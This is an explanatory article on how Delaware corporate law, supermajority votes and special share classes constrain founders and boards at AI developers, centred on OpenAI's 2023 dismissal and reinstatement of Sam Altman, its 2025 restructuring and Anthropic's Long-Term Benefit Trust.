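# How AI Companies' Governing Documents Constrain Founders and Boards: Supermajority Votes, Overrides and Succession Rules

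## Charters, bylaws and voting thresholds

A company's governing documents set out who chooses its directors, who can dismiss its chief executive, and how many votes it takes to change either rule. Most companies stay close to standard forms, but several artificial intelligence developers have written unusual ones. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, requires a two-thirds vote to dismiss its chief executive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of its board. Such clauses are meant to constrain founders, boards or investors. How much they do so depends on ordinary company law, which for both companies is the law of Delaware, the legal home of most large American corporations.

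### Who appoints whom

Stockholders elect directors, and directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document a company files with the state. Stockholders vote on directors at an annual meeting, and if the company fails to hold one, any stockholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order it. Stockholders can also act between annual meetings, because section 141(k) allows the holders of a majority of the votes to remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. The main exception is a staggered board, whose directors sit in two or three groups with terms ending in different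 years. Stockholders can remove these directors only for cause unless the charter says otherwise, so a hostile majority facing three groups normally has to win two annual elections before it holds most of the seats.

Someone with most of the votes therefore controls the chief executive's job only indirectly, and Delaware judges enforce that limit. John Gorman, who could vote a majority of the stock in Westech Capital, a financial holding company in Austin, Texas, wanted to remove its chief executive, Gary Salamone. In July 2014 Gorman signed a written consent amending the bylaws, the company's internal rules on meetings, officers and votes, so that stockholders could dismiss officers themselves and the board had to "immediately implement" the result. He then used the new bylaw to dismiss Salamone and take the job. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), Vice Chancellor Noble held the bylaw invalid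 and the dismissal ineffective. He reasoned that a bylaw can set the process by which a board decides but cannot take a substantive business decision away from it, and he could hardly imagine a board setting long-term strategy without control over who runs the company. He also worried that the stockholders could install their candidate, the board could replace him, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely.

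Noble advised a majority stockholder to use his votes to reconstitute the board, "if he can". That qualification mattered at Westech because a voting agreement governed the choice of directors, and an earlier lawsuit over it had left Gorman and one ally on a board with three opponents. At a telephone meeting in February 2015, the ally moved to dismiss Salamone. The other three directors voted to adjourn before the motion came to a vote. Gorman and his ally then reconvened on another line and voted to dismiss Salamone. Noble ruled that vote ineffective too, because two directors were not a majority of a board that had at least four.

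Three years later the same court reached a similar result in a case about a company called TradingScreen. Holders of most of its common stock had tried to replace the chief executive by written consent, although the bylaws left that choice to the board, according to the law firm Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Invalidates Written Consent* (2018). The law firm Hodgson Russ notes in *Gorman v. Salamone* that a charter can expressly reserve to stockholders the power to remove officers, but Gorman had no such charter provision.

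### Votes without ownership

The Delaware Code allows a company's charter to create classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. When the statute requires a majority or other proportion of the stock, it means that proportion of the votes, not of the shares. Under the charter of Bumble, the dating-app company, as Vice Chancellor Laster summarised it, each share has ten votes if one of the company's "Principal Stockholders" owns it and one vote otherwise. Shares with extra votes are called supervoting shares, and founders usually hold them. If one holder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, that holder needs only a little over one-eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%, to cast more than half of the votes.

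Under section 141(d), a charter can also give the holders of any class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, whatever the class is worth, and can give some directors more votes than others. Under section 141(k), only the class that elected such a director can remove him or her without cause. The holder of a single share of a special class, with no right to profits, can therefore control a majority of the board, and investors who own all the other stock cannot vote to remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) uses this kind of right to elect directors through its own class of stock.

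### Where a constraint can sit

The charter is the strongest place for a supermajority requirement. Section 102(b)(4) of the Delaware Code permits a charter to require, for any corporate action, a larger vote of stockholders or directors than the statute does. Under section 242, the board must first adopt a resolution declaring a charter amendment advisable, and then holders of a majority of the outstanding votes must approve it. If the amendment would adversely alter the rights of one class, that class must also approve it in a separate vote. Under section 242(b)(4), if a charter requires a supermajority, meaning any vote larger than a simple majority, only the same supermajority can alter or repeal the requirement. Without this rule, holders of 51% of the votes could abolish an 85% requirement and then do whatever it had prevented.

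The board must approve a charter amendment before investors can vote on it, so whoever elects most of the directors can block one. This is a problem for investors who want to be able to remove an oversight body they did not choose, and it explains the use of override clauses, which let one group, usually a supermajority of stockholders, change or abolish such a body without its consent. One way to write such a clause is to use Section 102(d), which lets a charter term depend on outside facts, including a decision by "any person or body". The charter could then state in advance that a class loses its rights once a given share of stockholders votes for that.

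Bylaws are easier to change than charters. Stockholders can always amend them, and directors can too if the charter gives them the power. If a simple majority of directors can amend the bylaws, that majority could amend a bylaw requiring a two-thirds board vote to dismiss the chief executive, and then dismiss him. To prevent this, a drafter has to raise the vote for amending that bylaw as well, or put the rule in the charter, where the statutory lock applies.

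Bylaws also have less room than charters to raise voting thresholds. The bylaws of Nutrisystem, a weight-loss company, required a vote of two-thirds of the stockholders' voting power to remove a director, and a stockholder sued in February 2016. In *Frechter v. Zier*, according to a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, Vice Chancellor Glasscock ruled in January 2017 that the provision violated section 141(k). That section gives a majority the power to remove directors and makes no exception for bylaws, whereas section 141(b), on votes among directors, lets a majority of those present decide "unless the certificate of incorporation or the bylaws" require more.

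A two-thirds rule in the bylaws is therefore invalid when it protects directors from removal by stockholders, but the statute expressly supports one that protects a chief executive from removal by directors. Noble came close to addressing the second case in a footnote, where he wrote that a bylaw which merely prescribed a method for the board to remove officers "would perhaps be permissible". He also warned that a bylaw can be procedural on its face and still intrude too far on the board's authority. A challenger could therefore argue that a high enough threshold prevents the board from performing what he called one of its most important functions. The opposing argument from the text of section 141(b) seems stronger to me, but a company that wants to avoid the question can put the threshold in its charter.

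A company can also limit its board through a contract with some of its stockholders. The investment bank Moelis & Co. had a contract with its founder that required the board to get his consent before taking various actions. In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that those terms were void because section 141(a) reserves such decisions to the board unless the charter provides otherwise. Within months, the legislature responded with section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, which took effect on August 1, 2024, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). It lets a company promise stockholders not to do certain things, or not to do them without a named person's consent. The promise is unenforceable if it contradicts the charter, or if the law would forbid the same term in a charter.

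In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court also reversed the Moelis ruling. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026), the court reasoned that the agreement's terms were voidable, not void, because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter, and that a stockholder who sued nine years after the agreement was too late. It did not decide whether the terms were valid. For a founder or an investor, one advantage of a contract over a bylaw is that later stockholders ordinarily cannot change it by vote without the parties' agreement. Delaware's legislature can change the corporation law that governs all these documents, but the state constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house (Jenkins, 2026).

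Trust agreements bind the people who vote the shares. Under section 218 of the Delaware Code, stockholders may transfer their stock to trustees, who vote it for the period and on the terms the agreement sets. The agreement's own wording largely determines who may amend it. Trustees have power over the company only through their shares, and the charter defines what those shares can do. A charter amendment could therefore remove a trust's power without changing the trust agreement, which is why the separate class vote under section 242 matters so much to a body like Anthropic's Trust.

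### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their charters. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. On balance, this duty gives directors more freedom. A director meets it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the public or to the people affected. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors who fail to balance these interests but have no conflict of interest are not considered to have acted disloyally or in bad faith, so a charter can spare them from paying damages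 for the failure.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, at a company listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. At a private company worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would need shares worth about $2 billion. If the same company listed its shares, they would need only $2 million worth, or 0.002% of the total. A listing therefore lets far more stockholders sue, though the same lenient standard still applies to directors' decisions. The company must also report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

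A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) used to need a two-thirds vote to give up that status. Amendments in July 2020 abolished this requirement (Potter Anderson, *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations*, 2020) and replaced it with a majority of the outstanding shares (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law*, 2020). A PBC can now drop its public purpose the same way it makes any other charter amendment, by a board resolution and a majority vote, unless its charter sets a higher threshold.

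### The arithmetic of a threshold

If a decision needs a share *t* of all the votes, anyone holding more than 1 − *t* can block it. That means more than one-third of the votes when the threshold is two-thirds, and more than 15% when it is 85%. These holders can block a decision without voting, because when the threshold is a share of all outstanding votes, not voting has the same effect as voting no. If an override needs 85% of the outstanding votes and holders of 90% take part, 85 of every 90 votes cast, or 94.4%, must be in favour. If holders of only 84% take part, the override fails even if they all support it.

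Issuing new shares can also dilute a blocking stake. A holder with 16 of 100 votes can stop a proposal that needs 85% approval, but if the company issues ten more voting shares to other people, that holder has 16 of 110 votes, or 14.5%, and can no longer block it alone. Issuing more shares can be easier for companies with listed shares, because section 242(d) of the Delaware Code lets them raise the number of shares they may issue if more votes are cast for the increase than against it, unless the charter expressly requires otherwise.

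Boards are small, and people do not divide into fractions, so thresholds round upward.

| Directors on the board | Majority of all directors | Two-thirds of all directors | Directors needed to block two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

A two-thirds rule requires the same number of votes as a simple majority on a board of four or six directors. With five directors, it requires four votes instead of three, so a chief executive who sits on the board and may vote on his own dismissal needs only one ally to keep the job.

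Whether a vote is counted against all directors or only those present can matter more than the fraction required. Under the default rule in section 141(b), a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of seven, four can meet and three can dismiss the chief executive. A two-thirds vote of the directors present would still need only three of those four, while two-thirds of all directors would need five. Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent, and the charter or bylaws may restrict even that. A chief executive with a board seat can therefore block a dismissal by written consent by not signing.

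### Who a supermajority protects

A high voting threshold favours whoever wants to keep things as they are. The old two-thirds requirement applied both to becoming a PBC and to ceasing to be one, so it helped investors in ordinary companies who did not want a public purpose imposed on them, as well as those in PBCs who wanted to keep one.

A supermajority requirement for dismissing a chief executive protects the executive from the directors, whether they are acting rashly or have found a serious problem. It gives little protection from anyone who can replace the directors. A stockholder who can remove and elect the whole board, for example, can install a new one that votes unanimously for dismissal.

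When stockholders can vote to abolish an oversight body, a supermajority requirement protects that body from investors. How well it does so depends on who holds enough votes to block the override. If an override needs 85% of the votes and the founders hold 16%, the founders can keep the body in place for as long as they want, so it depends on the support of people it may have to overrule.

Investors may want protection from an overseer with no money at stake. They can ask for a rule that the company may not sell itself or change its charter without the consent of a large share of their stock, or for a clause that lets holders of a large enough share override the overseer. If an override requires 85%, the overseer is protected against any smaller group of investors. Lowering the threshold to 75% would make an override easier and weaken that protection. The Trust at Anthropic is subject to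 an override of this kind, and bargaining over such a clause is largely about the threshold.

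## OpenAI in November 2023: a board with the power to dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit without stockholders, so no outside group could vote its directors out or override them. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had the job back, and three of the four directors who dismissed him had given up their seats. The dispute left an unusually full public record because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others, later sued the company, and the case brought out private messages and sworn testimony from many of the people involved.

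### The documents in force

By 2023 the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled a large business through a chain of companies (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*). The nonprofit owned the general partner of a for-profit partnership, meaning the partner that runs it while the others only put in money or work. The general partner also managed the partnership's operating company, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, with anything above it going to the nonprofit. They also signed agreements that put the mission ahead of profit, and the operating company's agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had put in billions of dollars but had no seat on the nonprofit's board (BBC, *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*).

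The nonprofit's directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose. Unlike the directors of a public benefit corporation, they did not have to give any weight to investors' profit. Altman presented this as a safeguard. He told Congress in May 2023 that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors", as quoted in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring. The next month he told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important", a remark that Ray's Curation (2023) reposted from a Wired article.

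The board's power to dismiss the chief executive was an ordinary one. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, contains the nonprofit's charter and its bylaws of January 2016. The bylaws let the board remove any officer "with or without cause", gave the chief executive no special protection, and allowed a majority of the directors present at a meeting to act for the board.

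A less ordinary clause made the directors the nonprofit's only members, roughly the equivalent of its stockholders. As members, they elected and removed one another, and a majority could do so in writing, without a meeting or notice. The rules were stricter when they acted as a board. A special meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, and a decision without a meeting required every director's signature, including the chief executive's while he had a seat. But a majority of the members could first remove him from the board in writing without telling him, and the remaining directors could then dismiss him as chief executive if they all signed the decision.

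This mechanism had two possible flaws. The charter states that the nonprofit has no members, and a charter outranks bylaws. The practical result would probably have been the same, because, as Aprill and colleagues note, Delaware law treats whoever elects a nonprofit's directors as its members when its documents are silent on membership. OpenAI may also have amended the bylaws after 2016. The 2016 version capped the board at seven, but at least eight people sat on it in early 2023, according to the resignations listed in Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* still relied on the January 2016 text for the board's powers a few days after the dismissal.

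### How four directors came to agree

| Director | Position in November 2023 | OpenAI employee | Voted to dismiss Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Yes | No |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chair | Yes | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | No | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | No | Yes |
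| Helen Toner | Researcher at a Georgetown University policy centre | No | Yes |

The board had six directors, so the three outsiders needed the vote of one of Altman's colleagues to reach a majority of four. A two-thirds rule like the one OpenAI adopted in 2025 for dismissing its chief executive would also have required four votes.

Sutskever provided the fourth vote. Questioned by Musk's lawyers in October 2025, he testified in *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had thought it unfeasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Two directors, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, resigned in March and July 2023, which cut the votes needed for a dismissal from five to four.

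At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, as a disappearing email, because he thought that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear".

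The directors had another reason for secrecy, since a majority could remove them too. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic. He testified that he had discussed her leaving the board with Altman and had supported it at least at one point. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted during the crisis, argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to fill the empty seats with allies. The three executives held three of six votes and would have held three of five without Toner. That majority depended on Sutskever siding with Altman, and by November he no longer did. Still, because four directors could remove another without notice, whichever side acted first had a large advantage.

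### The five days

The four directors signed the papers on Thursday, November 16. According to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, the papers ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. If the four had already removed Altman and Brockman as members, their signatures were enough under the 2016 bylaws, and the calls the next day only delivered the news. If Altman and Brockman were still directors at the signing, the written dismissal needed two more signatures.

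At noon on Friday, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him. According to Znews' *Cuộc họp 15 phút sa thải Sam Altman*, Sutskever separately told Brockman at 12:23 that he had lost his board seat but could stay as president. Almost immediately afterwards, the board published a statement, OpenAI (2023), accusing Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board said this hindered the directors in their responsibilities but gave no example. Brockman quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed reports that three more people had left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

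The board had chosen an interim chief executive who did not defend its decision. Toner later testified that Murati wanted the directors to "legitimize" the dismissal before she would serve, and did not see that her own support would have helped greatly to legitimize it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting on the episode, describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. According to Sutskever, the executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this was inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

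Over the weekend the board negotiated with Altman while it looked for another chief executive. It also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put them in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. He said the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces texts between Altman and Murati on Sunday from the court exhibits. They show how little control the board had over the interim chief executive it had appointed. D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on a new arrangement and wanted until the end of the day. Altman told Murati that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said that would not work. Murati reported back to Altman from her talks with the directors, told him who would replace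 her, and confirmed that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him. Altman also asked whether Microsoft buying OpenAI would give the board the governance it wanted. That night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

Altman also texted Murati on Sunday that staff should organise a petition "of everyone saying they will quit and join", and added that if the company could not be recovered, "we have a new thing and the compute and the ip". By Monday Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman, and Nadella had offered jobs to every OpenAI employee. In their letter, staff threatened to follow Altman and Brockman unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. Field gives more than 750 signatures, while *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026),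 from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, relays Bloomberg's count of more than 700 out of about 770 staff. Those figures put the share between 91% and 97%.

After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the board's four votes. They settled late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, at first without a board seat. D'Angelo stayed on, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, though nobody with a legal right to remove them forced them out. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and the new board would commission an investigation. Under the 2016 bylaws only the sitting directors could elect new ones, so the board that had dismissed Altman had to vote in its own replacements.

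### What the documents did not cover

During the crisis, the columnist Matt Levine wrote that the board had all the governance rights and could keep running OpenAI forever "as a technical matter", but that this would be worth little if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

The governing documents gave the directors no power to stop employees from resigning, and many employees had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of existing shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and within a day of the dismissal The Information reported that the sale was in jeopardy. Aprill and colleagues argue that the protest letter would have meant more if its signatories had not stood to profit from selling shares.

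Money was not everyone's reason for signing the letter, though. Rosie Campbell, a signatory who had worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified at Musk's trial. According to Sarkari Forms, she said she had feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The letter therefore does not show how many employees thought the board was wrong about Altman, or how many would have moved, since almost all of them signed and the board gave way before they had to choose.

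Microsoft's influence came from supplying the computing power on which OpenAI's models ran. It could withhold that power, according to another article in Fortune (2023) published during the crisis. There seems to be no evidence that Microsoft threatened to do so, and its offer of jobs may have been enough. The offer would have let 700 people leave together and carry on with much the same work, which required a very large supply of specialised chips that hardly any other employer had.

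The directors could have spoken more freely but largely chose not to. Altman testified in 2026 that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" and that the board had offered little justification beyond saying he had not been forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). Some of the silence may have been caution. On Sunday evening Altman was already worried that the directors were preparing lawsuits against him, and Toner later said that a company lawyer had pressured her, which she called an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Employees spent five days deciding whether to side with Altman without knowing the details of the board's accusation.

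### What came out later

The new board's investigation was the first attempt to establish what had happened. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed Sutskever among others, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The review also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. The review is limited evidence because it was commissioned by the board that had replaced the directors under examination, and because OpenAI published only a summary.

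That May, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She later testified at trial that this had not surprised her because she was used to the board knowing little, and that a "pattern of behavior" rather than any one act had led to the dismissal (Robertson and Lopatto 2026, reporting live). Directors also complained that they had not known Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman maintained that he did not benefit from it.

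Her account and the review's conclusion conflict less than they seem to. The former directors objected that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety. That loss of trust matters a great deal to a board whose main job is supervision, even if no particular product was dangerous.

Sutskever's deposition, however, weakens the board's case. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. In his memo, he had accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought a new model needed to go before an internal safety board. His information came from Murati. He had never asked Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through that review. He listed several other people in the memo whom the directors might talk to, but knew of no discussion about doing so. He said he had not changed his view of the facts,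 but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Murati stood by her criticism in recorded testimony, describing Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", as The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reported. She also said her concerns were entirely about management, and in June 2026 she told a conference that OpenAI would probably have collapsed had she not worked to bring Altman back. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In an email to colleagues that Sunday, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, attributed the dismissal to Sutskever's growing disagreements with Altman. The email appears in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026).

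The trial did not decide between these accounts. Musk claimed that Altman and others had turned a charity to profit, and the dismissal was used as evidence about Altman's honesty and the nonprofit's control. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers excluded the WilmerHale investigation (Atkins, 2026, *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial*), so the jury could not weigh it against the directors' testimony. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on May 18, 2026, and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

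### A failed clause or a misused one

The philosopher Toby Ord said in the Wired article that quoted Altman's remark about the board, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." On this reading, the removal clause was never a real constraint. Aprill and colleagues come close to the same view. They think the directors were acting responsibly if the reported concerns about Altman were accurate, but that he had gathered so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that he, not the board, was in charge. According to TIME, Anthropic's general counsel spent that week assuring the company's investors and clients that its own structure ruled out a repeat.

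The opposing view is that the clause worked and the directors used it badly. The dismissal took effect on the day they announced it, without a court order, and no legal challenge to it succeeded. On this view, their mistakes were in how they prepared for the dismissal and handled its aftermath. They appointed Murati interim chief executive without securing her public support, although much of the evidence against Altman had come from her. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If she was right, a well-prepared conversation with Murati might have changed what happened that week. The directors also had no permanent successor ready, and they misjudged the staff. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

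I find the second view more persuasive about the first two days and the first view more persuasive about what followed. The directors could not easily have prepared better while keeping their plan secret, and they had some reason to think secrecy necessary, since Altman could have used the same majority rule against them. Consulting Murati's colleagues, Microsoft or the wider staff would have tested the memo's claims and built support, but it would also have given Altman time to find a fourth vote or persuade Sutskever. A clause that allows removal without notice makes a surprise dismissal easy, but the surprise makes it harder to win the support of 770 employees.

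Toner's reply to the executives points to the only course that would have kept Altman out whatever the staff did. The directors had no duty to preserve the company's value, so they could have stayed on the board and let employees leave. But most of those employees would probably have gone on building AI under Altman at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. A director who wanted the mission to govern the technology, and not just OpenAI's own conduct, could reasonably have seen Altman's return under a new board as the smaller loss.

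## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the two-thirds vote to remove the chief executive

On October 28, 2025, nearly two years after Altman's return, OpenAI replaced the legal structure under which four directors had dismissed him. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC (the Group), a public benefit corporation whose investors hold ordinary stock with no cap on returns. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors, and those directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Bylaws adopted the same month reportedly allow a dismissal only if two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors agree.

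### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the business, while the nonprofit would own a minority stake and pay for projects in health care, education and science. One reason was that the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap on investors' returns (Fried and Reiter 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*).

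The plan needed the acquiescence of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it mainly operates, because both supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both offices pressed OpenAI to change course, and in May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics that opposed the restructuring, noted at the time that OpenAI had reportedly not decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the new company's directors or executives.

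Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*, reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Rights that stop an outsider from replacing the board also protect its current directors, whether or not they put the mission first.

### What OpenAI's Class N stock does

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

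The Foundation's control does not depend on those percentages. It comes from a separate class of shares, OpenAI's Class N common stock. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement that OpenAI signed, sets out what the class can do. The Foundation's board alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them. The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

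- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of its charter that states its public benefit;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for some issues of its Class B common stock;
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock.

The Foundation keeps these rights as long as it holds the stock, and only its board can decide to give the stock up. Investors have no override clause, so the other stockholders could not abolish the Foundation's powers even by a unanimous vote.

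The memorandum does not specify how many votes the Foundation's board needs to remove a Group director. OpenAI says only that the Foundation can replace directors "at any time". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which draws on the Group's filed charter, describes the requirement simply as a board vote. Unless the Foundation's charter or bylaws require more, Delaware's default majority rule applies. The Foundation had ten directors after two joined in July 2026. Removal would take six votes if all ten attended, or four if only a quorum of six attended.

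Other stockholders have a weaker power of removal. According to the same statement, a two-thirds stockholder vote can remove Group directors, but no more than one-third of the board in any twelve months. This appears to be a concession to investors, who under section 141(k) would otherwise have no such power without cause. If votes are proportional to shareholdings and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares must support it. Microsoft could then defeat the proposal by not voting. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 20%, the required share would fall to about 83%. Investors could not choose the replacements after a successful vote, because the Foundation fills every seat.

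### The two-thirds rule

According to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026), dismissing the chief executive now takes two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors, where previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. OpenAI adopted the bylaws in October 2025, and the rule came to light in May 2026 during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, in court documents from the Columbia law professor David Schizer. Schizer was an expert witness for Musk, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) counted an expert on nonprofit governance, probably him, among three witnesses on May 7 who suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

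In May 2026 the Group's board had seven voting directors, Altman and six outsiders. Zico Kolter, a member of the Foundation's board, attended Group meetings without a vote. If dismissal required two-thirds of the outsiders, or four votes, Altman would have needed three of them on his side to keep his job. Drecksler says he needed only two, which would be correct if dismissal required two-thirds of all seven voting directors, or five votes. Drecksler's figure and the rule counting only outsiders can't both be right.

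The discrepancy over whether Altman's own vote counts stopped mattering in July 2026, when David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards and brought the number of outside directors to eight. Removing him takes six votes whether the two-thirds is measured against those eight or against all nine directors. If Altman opposed his dismissal, all six would have to come from outside directors, so three of them could now keep him in office.

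| Board | Voting directors | Non-employee directors | Majority of the whole board | Two-thirds of non-employee directors | Non-employee directors who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, November 2023 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Group, October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Group, May 2026 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Group, after July 2026 additions | 9 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Group, if one outsider then left for the Foundation alone | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

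When every director attends, the two-thirds rule has usually required no more votes than an ordinary majority of the Group's board, except with the board of nine, where it requires one more. The rule matters more when some directors are absent. By default, five of nine directors make a quorum, and three of those five could dismiss the chief executive. If the two-thirds counts every outside director in office, as Drecksler's description implies, six must agree however many attend. This would protect Altman from a small group acting while others are away, although the directors who dismissed him in 2023 were a majority of the full board.

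The two-thirds rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, because all three non-employee directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, voted for it and two would have been enough to meet the requirement. If the rule had been in the bylaws, which can raise the vote that directors need but not lower it, the three would still have needed a fourth vote, which came from Sutskever. If it had been in a charter, which can give some directors extra votes, two of them might have been able to dismiss Altman without the support of any employee director. Either way, the rule would not have changed what the employees and Microsoft did next.

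Drecksler also cites a 2024 finding by ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, that just over one-third of S&P 500 companies still used supermajority rules. Such rules usually govern stockholder votes, so the figure is weak evidence of how many companies protect a chief executive from their own directors.

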